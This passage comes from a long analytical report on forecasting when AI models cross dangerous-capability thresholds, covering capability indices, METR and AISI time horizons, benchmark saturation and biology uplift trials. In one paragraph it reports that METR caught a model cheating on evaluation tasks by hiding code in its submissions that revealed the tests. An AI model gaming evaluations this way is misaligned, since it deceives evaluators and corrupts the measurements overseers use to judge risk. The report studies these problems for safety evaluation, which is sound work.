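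The best reply is that a threshold forecast doesn't need a natural unit, only a scale on which past progress was regular enough to predict later scores. The forecaster can choose whether to fit the straight line to a or to h by testing both fits on models released afterwards. The final prediction is a pass rate and a date, which anyone can check without agreeing on what a unit of ability means.

This reply doesn't justify claims that AI became twice as capable or that progress doubled in speed, since both depend on the choice of scale. Claims about small differences are safer because any smooth rescaling is nearly linear over a short range. Stretching the scale therefore changes a result like "three months ahead of trend" very little, but it can change a projection several years beyond the data much more.

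### One general score and one dangerous skill

The two-step method also assumes that the dangerous skill keeps its past relationship with general ability. Developers can change that relationship by training for the skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its general score predicted. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

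Removing a skill would cause the opposite error. If a developer took virology papers out of the training data, a model's virology score might fall while its mathematics and coding scores hardly changed. The general index would then overestimate the model's biological skill.

Safeguards can limit the dangerous help a model gives without changing its underlying skill. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. But *Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that it either refuses those requests or passes them to a weaker model. A general score for the shared model would therefore overstate how much Fable 5 could help a member of the public carry out an attack. The score would still be relevant if someone stole the model or the classifiers failed.

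*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one, so it can represent a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. This requires estimating more parameters from the same sparse table. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI tracks the skill of interest more closely, but it uses far fewer tests, and most of them measure writing exploits rather than finding flaws.

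For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used its general index as one piece of evidence on whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research. For the biological and chemical weapons thresholds, it relied instead on dedicated tests and expert assessments.

A forecaster can check whether general ability still predicts a dangerous skill by comparing each new model's score with the two-step prediction. With the earlier example's slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 165 should pass 62% of the dangerous test. If it passes 80%, it is 0.9 logits above the prediction, which equals nine ECI points, or about seven months of general progress. One such result could be chance. If several models in a row beat the prediction by a growing margin, the skill is improving faster than general ability, and the forecaster should give more weight to the dangerous test's own trend.

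## Measuring ability by the length of tasks completed

A score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who doesn't know which models scored 150. METR's time horizons instead measure ability by how long humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. A policy can state its threshold in the same unit, for example the ability to carry out cyberattacks that would take an expert a full working day.

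### METR's procedure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and writing graphics-chip code that makes a trading program run up to 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

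The procedure has five steps:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task with the same instructions and tools as the AI model, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (Times of one hour and four hours give two hours.) If there are no reliable times for a task, use an expert's estimate.
2. Have the model attempt each task about six times, and check successful attempts for cheating.
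3. Fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This is the horizon.
5. Repeat for other models, plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fit a straight line to the record-setting models. The slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are, and models usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. The professionals METR hires average about five years of relevant experience but don't know the project in advance, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

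Many tasks are variations on one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate the fit. A family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a family of one, rather than nine times.

### Calculating one horizon

The fitted curve for one model has the form

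logit(P) = α − β log₂ t

where P is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The logit falls by β each time the task length doubles. Suppose the fit for a hypothetical model gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its predicted success rates are:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 4 hours | 37% |
| 16 hours | 15% |

Solving for the time at which the chance of success equals q gives

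log₂ t = (α − logit(q))/β

The logit of 50% is zero, so log₂ t is 4.2/0.6 = 7 and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so log₂ t is 4.69 and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

The 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, which is also roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in their data. The ratio depends only on β. If β is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate, but the 80% horizon reaches any given length later. With a doubling time of four months, a fivefold gap delays it by about nine months.

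The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The lack of measurements at that level is a serious gap for any threshold that concerns reliable performance.

### The doubling time from 2025 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Growth might have sped up in 2024. Extending the trend, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at the seven-month rate.

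In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous version. People had completed timed runs of only five of the 31, and the times for the rest are estimates.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| Original tasks, updated to late 2025 | Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
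| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the change of tasks. Within Time Horizon 1.1, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year on the trend from 2019 and 17-fold on the trend from 2024.

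The new tasks still shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. A trend line through those two models alone would double every 172 days on the old figures and every 151 days on the new ones, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

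*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information on the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to the report, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The new figure of 3.6 months is strong evidence that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued in 2026, but much weaker evidence that growth sped up further. The January estimates already included one of 2.9 months for models since 2024, and the tasks have changed again, so the fall from seven months to 3.6 does not show a steady acceleration.

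According to Newsroom America, one of the update's tests of judgment had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on tasks that a computer can check may not apply to such work.

Cheating can also make a horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it had to pass. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures makes the horizon too low if the model could have solved the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes gives the model credit for a different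 skill.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of them and uses expert estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon, with a fixed token cap.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for models released since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. The later starting date may explain some or all of the drop, since starting later also shortened the doubling time in METR's data.

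The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so no single model is responsible for the fast trend. But this check can't reveal errors that affect several models at once. All the longer horizons depend on the same six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for them. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every recent horizon is too long.

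AISI also calculated from METR's software results that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The agreement is reassuring because the tasks are different, though many of the models are the same.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found slower growth in its own study of cyberattack skills, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Using a larger token budget raised the measured horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours without any change to the model. That increase is almost 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the 5.7-month rate. A forecast based on the smaller-budget result would put an eight-hour horizon nearly eight months away, even though the model had already passed that threshold with the larger budget.

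### Projecting from 16 minutes to 8 hours

If the doubling time stays constant, the time to reach a target horizon is

months = D × log₂(target/current)

where D is the doubling time in months. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on its cyber tasks. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 30 times as long, and log₂ 30 is 4.9, so the horizon has to double 4.9 times. Counting from the model's release at the end of September 2025 gives these dates:

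| Doubling time | Months to reach 8 hours | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 20 | June 2027 |
| 4.7 months | 23 | August 2027 |
| 5.0 months | 25 | October 2027 |
| 8 months | 39 | January 2029 |

The change in AISI's estimate between November and February therefore moves the date by 16 months, whereas omitting any single model moves it by at most three months.

All four dates are too late for the frontier, because Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best model on cyber tasks when it came out. If the best model at the time had a horizon of 32 minutes, the projection would need one fewer doubling, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would give 18 months instead of 23. Starting from the fitted frontier trend line avoids this problem.

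Models reached the target much sooner than projected. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap, which puts its 80% horizon above eight hours. The low starting point could explain the whole error only if the frontier horizon in September 2025 had been about two and a half hours, nine times Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the error probably came from the assumed growth rate, whether or not the jump marks a lasting break in the trend.

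Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar projection for software in January 2026. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though it was measured on a newer set of tasks.

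### Errors in the human times

A forecaster can get the growth rate right even if all the human completion times are wrong by the same factor. If every time is c times too long, a true horizon of h is measured as ch. Since log₂(ch) = log₂ c + log₂ h, the trend line on a log scale moves up by log₂ c and keeps its slope.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from an estimate. When ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with this uncertainty included, the confidence intervals on the time horizons widened by 14% and the doubling time barely changed. However, a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

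How much that matters depends on how the threshold is defined. If it is "the tasks that AISI labels as eight hours", an error of the same factor in every label doesn't change the projected date. If it is eight hours of a real expert's time, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by between five and six months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time and by almost ten months at the 8-month doubling time.

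METR estimates how long tasks take humans using only successful attempts, which is another source of error. Kwa and colleagues had 558 timed human attempts at their main set of tasks, and only 286 succeeded. Many of the people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the recorded times are probably too short for a typical professional. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

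Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious for a forecast because they change the slope of the trend. Suppose the times for 15-minute tasks are correct but the tasks labelled as eight hours really take 12. A series of models that progressed from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would have made 5.6 doublings instead of 5, so its true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one. This could happen if METR's strongest testers worked on the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether they did without more data.

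The opposite distortion is also possible. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time shorter than seven months. They suspected that the people estimating task lengths had underestimated the easy tasks more than the hard ones, which would exaggerate the growth.

The choice of which humans to time can matter more than any of these corrections. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5–18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 11 to 20 months at the 4.7-month rate. A policy that refers to "a day of expert work" should say whether the expert already knows the system.

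### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic model assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, as in item response theory, and let difficulty rise by different amounts with each doubling of human time.

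Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend wasn't just noise, Nguyen and Fithian held out groups of task families and predicted the models' success on them. Their two methods scored better on average than a standard logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of those models the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

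An invented example shows how this could distort a projection. Suppose AI ability grows by one unit every six months, and each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings but requires only 0.8 units of ability growth, which takes less than five months. A forecaster who measured growth over this range would get a doubling time of 1.2 months and expect an eight-hour horizon five months after the 30-minute one, but reaching it would take two years.

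METR's published trend is less vulnerable than this example suggests, because METR's logistic curve can't bend to follow the flat stretch and averages over it instead. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons, after rescaling, almost exactly match their estimates of the models' underlying ability. Their corrected horizons match those estimates less closely. METR's straight line may therefore mainly show a trend in ability, even though its axis is labeled in hours. It can still be useful for extrapolation, but some of the hour values may be wrong.

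AISI's 16-minute starting point lies within the flat range. AISI uses different tasks and a different success level (80%), so the same bend may not appear, but its trend is worth testing in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in METR's suite.

### Where human time fails to predict success

People can take a long time over a task because it requires many steps, careful reading or a lot of typing, some of which may be easy for AI. Other tasks are quick only for people with the right experience. A virologist with ten years in the laboratory might need two minutes to spot the mistake in a failed experiment. AISI acknowledges both problems, saying that AI struggles with some tasks that are quick for people and easily completes others that people find hard.

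METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A software horizon is therefore weak evidence of when models will reach the same horizon in another skill.

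The method hardly works in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak correlation between the time video-understanding tasks take humans and AI success on them. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success barely depends on task length, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a small change in the success rate can move the point where the curve crosses 50% from minutes to days.

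Before using a horizon, a forecaster can check how well human completion time predicts model success by grouping the tasks by length and plotting each group's success rate against model release date. If it predicts well, the lines will be well apart, with short tasks at the top. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly coincide.

Models also do worse on messier tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues found this by scoring their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features of real projects such as limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Success rates still rose at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks, which suggests that models reach a given horizon later on messy tasks but improve about as quickly.

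Naam (2026) disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared 80% horizons based on METR's data with internal results from OpenAI and Google, and found that the METR-based figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

The comparison is indirect, because Naam inferred the METR-based horizons from the models' ECI scores. Differences in the human times could also explain part of the gap, if the companies measured tasks by how long they take staff who know the code. His finding that the gap is growing is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference in human times can't explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR-based projections implied. However, that finding covers only four months, while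 Kwa and colleagues' evidence covers several years of models.

For tasks that take several weeks, human time may stop being a useful measure even in software. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Cotra argues that most very long projects can also be partly divided this way. A team can split up a month of programming more easily than an hour of debugging. If AI agents could divide projects in the same way, a model with an 80-hour horizon might be able to make progress on projects of any size.

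Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Horizons measured in team time would be a new series, and a forecaster would have to remeasure some of the older models and tasks to connect it to the existing trend.

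## Scores near the ceiling and thresholds placed there

A time horizon has no maximum, but the suite used to measure it has a longest task. By spring 2026 the best models were solving most of the longest tasks that AISI and METR had, and their scores on many ordinary tests were close to 100%. Scores this near the ceiling no longer separate better models from worse, a problem called saturation. Saturation causes the most trouble when a policy's warning level is also near the ceiling.

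### How precision falls as scores rise

One more success on a 40-task suite raises the logit much more near the top than in the middle, and a perfect score has no finite logit. The estimate of the logit also becomes less precise as scores approach the ceiling.

The table gives the standard error of the logit in months of progress. For n tasks and a pass rate of p, that standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). The conversion assumes that frontier models gain 1.5 logits a year on the test, as in the earlier two-step forecast.

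| Pass rate on 40 tasks | Logits gained from one more success | Standard error, logits | Standard error, months of progress | Tasks needed to match the precision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 63 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 111 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 5.8 | 211 |
| 97.5% | No finite value | 1.01 | 8.1 | 410 |

The formula is only rough in the last rows, where the model fails one or two tasks. The uncertainty there is also lopsided. If a model solves all n tasks, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true success rate is 0.05^(1/n), which is 93% for 40 tasks, and the results don't rule out any higher rate, including 100%.

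### A perfect score on six tasks

Claude Mythos Preview has a perfect record on AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, but with only six tasks, the lower bound on its success rate is 61%. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still get all six right about one time in 20. Repeating the same six tasks would barely raise the bound, because repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result. The model's 80% horizon is probably longer than eight hours, but these six successes alone don't prove it. To raise the lower bound to 80%, AISI would need 14 such tasks, and the model would have to solve all of them.

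The upper end is much less certain. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 0.6 logits each time task length doubles, and that all six tasks take eight hours.

| True 50% horizon | Chance of solving all six tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 7% |
| 64 hours | 40% |
| 256 hours | 75% |
| 1,024 hours | 91% |

Going from a 64-hour horizon to a 1,024-hour one takes four doublings, or 19 months of progress at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time. Yet a perfect result is only 2.3 times as likely with the longer horizon. AISI therefore shows very wide upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its tasks are too short to measure how sharply the models' reliability drops on longer ones.

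METR ran into the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, even though the model was far from solving every task reliably. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. METR's interval for the model's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings. At METR's 4.3-month doubling time since 2023, that is 16 months of progress.

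When long tasks provide little information about a model, other parts of the data have more influence on the estimate. METR demonstrated this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real data include a few failures on very easy tasks, which make the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

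Correcting a mistake in METR's fitting procedure also lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also matter more for models with the longest horizons. METR has probably overestimated the longest task times the most, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Capping task times at eight hours reduced recent horizons by 10–15%. Changes like these alter the slope of the trend because they move its newest points much more than its older ones.

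METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at more than 16 hours, a range it considers unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. Even if a model solved all five, the lower confidence bound on its success rate at that length would be 55%. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. A nearly saturated suite can show a very large jump, but it can't measure the usual gain from one model generation to the next.

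### Ceilings below 100%

Some tests have a ceiling below 100% because some of their tasks are impossible. CyberGym gives models descriptions of 1,507 known software flaws and asks for an input that makes each program crash. A crash counts only if the same input doesn't also crash the patched version. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so it set the practical ceiling at 95%. It suspects the real ceiling is lower because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. Frontier models cause a crash of some kind in more than 95% of cases, so Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated.

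To succeed on an ExploitGym task, a model must use a flaw to run code of its own choosing, not just cause a crash. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60–70% of the 898 flaws allow this, and Epoch AI based its assumed ceiling of 65%, or about 584 flaws, on that estimate. With that ceiling, a model that exploits 292 flaws scores 32.5% on the published scale and 50% of what is achievable. If a policy set its warning level at 80% of all 898 flaws, no model could reach it.

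The exact ceiling hardly matters while scores are low. The table gives the logit of two published scores, adjusted for three possible ceilings:

| Published score | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 95% | Ceiling 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.73 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The choice of ceiling changes the estimate by about one month of progress at a score of 30% and by 13 months at 90%. Checking the unsolved tasks for errors is therefore most valuable when few of them are left, which is also when it takes the least work.

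### Warning levels near the top of a test

If a model fails most beginner-level hacking tasks after serious elicitation, it is very unlikely to carry out a complex attack alone. A nearly perfect score is weaker evidence that a model could carry out such an attack, because it mainly shows that the tested skills no longer limit the model.

It is also hard to tell when models reach a warning level near the ceiling. Suppose a policy requires action when a model scores at least 95% on a 40-task suite. A model with a true success rate of 90% is six months short of that level at 1.5 logits a year, but it has a 22% chance of solving at least 38 tasks. If developers release three such models, there is a 53% chance that at least one scores 95% or higher. A model whose true rate is exactly 95% scores below the level about a third of the time. After a perfect score, true rates of 93% and 99.9% are both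 plausible, and they are almost three years of progress apart, so the score can't show how far beyond the level a model is.

One example is the test of practical biological know-how in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, which has an expert level of 80%. Even if everyone agreed to leave out refusals and incomplete answers, Astra's score would be 86% with a 95% interval of about 73% to 94%, so the test is too small to show whether Astra is above the expert level.

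Once a test is saturated, as two of OpenAI's cyber tests were by September 2026, it can no longer help a developer rule out a capability. The developer must then rely on harder tests and expert judgment, or add safeguards without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Dropping difficult tasks from a test can keep testers from ever noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated tests of steadily improving models up to 2030. The threshold was a time horizon of roughly two weeks, and testers who ran short of money dropped the hardest tasks first. Simulated testers who measured the share of tasks solved, with harder tasks weighted more, noticed the crossing late and sometimes never, because removing the hardest tasks lowered the highest possible score. Testers who fitted a logistic curve to task length, as METR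 does, had no such delay.

The second result is probably too optimistic. Bova generated the simulated scores from logistic curves with a fixed slope, so the fitted curve was guaranteed to have the right shape. METR can't assume its curve has the right shape for real models, and its interval for Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain the method becomes with few long tasks.

A policy can set a threshold for the speed of progress instead of a fixed score. Anthropic did this in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research, not from growth in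 computing power or other inputs.

The speed of progress has no ceiling, but it is also hard to tell whether it has crossed this threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR, which had access to internal evidence, estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

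Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Whether progress appears to have doubled in speed also depends on the scale used to measure ability, as the discussion of item response theory showed. The newest models' ability scores determine whether progress has sped up, but they are the least certain because the benchmarks are saturated.

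### Biology scores above the expert baseline

Many biology tests compare models with human experts. People with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions. AISI reports that the best models scored about 40% below this baseline in 2022 and 60% above it in 2025, which works out to roughly 23% and 61% of the available marks. Models passed the experts on these questions in early 2024, on troubleshooting laboratory experiments in mid-2024, and on troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025.

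These crossings are fairly easy to date because the baselines are near the middle of each test's range, where scores are most precise. Their implications for safety are much harder to judge. Experts score below 50% on most of these tests partly because AISI made the questions difficult, so outscoring the experts shows that a model gives better written answers than they do. It does not show that someone using the model can do an expert's laboratory work.

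Scores relative to experts also have a ceiling, though it is less obvious. Experts score 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, so a perfect score would be 127% above theirs. AISI's best result, almost 90% above the expert score, is already about 84% of the available marks. Percentile ranks reach their ceiling even sooner. One leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers help with complex laboratory problems, so later models can gain only six percentile points.

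Safety policies mostly concern what people could do with a model's help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that OpenAI asks whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and that Anthropic asks whether they "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. Researchers call this extra help uplift and measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources such as web search.

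Uplift can be large on written work. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of people using only the internet of writing a feasible protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

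The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Some users were therefore limited by their ability to get and recognize good answers, and a stronger model may help them less than its higher score suggests. People could also learn to use existing models better, which would raise uplift without changing the test score.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.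 Nobody taught them the techniques, and the researchers who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

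A later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. The pooled estimate makes an average gain that large very unlikely for these novices and models. It is weaker evidence about the most skilled users, who may matter more for misuse.

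The choice of models probably does not explain the contrast with the written tests. Zhang and colleagues' participants could also use OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, yet their gain was about fourfold. Some of the gap comes from comparing accuracy on questions with completion of physical tasks. But the chat records also show that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show hand techniques better than text does.

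AISI reports a more worrying result from its own studies, in which novices with AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks and those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between more use and success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. AISI gives no sample sizes or success rates, so Hong and colleagues' larger trial deserves more weight for now. But the models in that trial were several generations old by late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

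Experts didn't accurately predict the laboratory results either. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both rates were far too high, and so was the predicted ratio between them.

A projected biology score can predict how well future models will answer similar questions under similar conditions. While scores are low, it can also suggest how soon missing knowledge will stop being an obstacle. It can't predict how many people will complete laboratory work, because that also depends on manual skill, equipment and how well people use the model.

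### Making room above the best models

Harder tests are the most direct remedy for saturation. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for example, separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. A developer can also choose a test suite on which the warning level falls near a 50% pass rate. With 40 tasks, the standard error there would be two and a half months of progress, compared with almost six months at a 95% pass rate.

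Models that score in the middle range on both an old suite and a new one can link the two, but they are available only briefly. Going from 10% to 90% on a suite takes 4.4 logits, or almost three years at 1.5 logits a year. If the new suite is three logits harder, new models score between 10% and 90% on both for only 11 months. Testers who wait until the old suite is saturated have to go back and run older models on the new one, and many of those models will score close to zero.

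Harder suites may saturate quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) relays a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that the firm's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has an interest in saying that public tests are useless, because his firm sells attack testing. Even so, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench only about three months after Epoch AI described that test as unsaturated, though leaked answers may have inflated the score. Keeping tasks secret protects against leaks, but better models could still solve them.

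Longer tasks are also expensive. Bova estimates from METR's data that the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubles when the time a person needs for it doubles, so a 64-hour task costs about eight times as much as an eight-hour one. Testers must also pay people to attempt the tasks. METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the update's title.

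Token caps cost almost nothing, but AISI's cap was already too high to stop Mythos Preview from getting a perfect score on the longest tasks. A lower cap would bring scores back below the ceiling, though the test would then measure how efficiently models use tokens more than what they can do. Such a test is a reasonable way to track progress, but a poor basis for a threshold for what attackers could do, because they can pay for more tokens.

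Long simulated attacks leave more room for scores to rise because testers can count completed steps even when no model finishes. AISI is building more of them and adding active defenders. But each network counts as only one task. Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy put the lower bound on its success rate there at 78%, but they don't show how often it would break into a different network. Measuring a trend would require many networks, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

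Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to forecast uplift itself without running a large human trial for every model. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and suggest fitting

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

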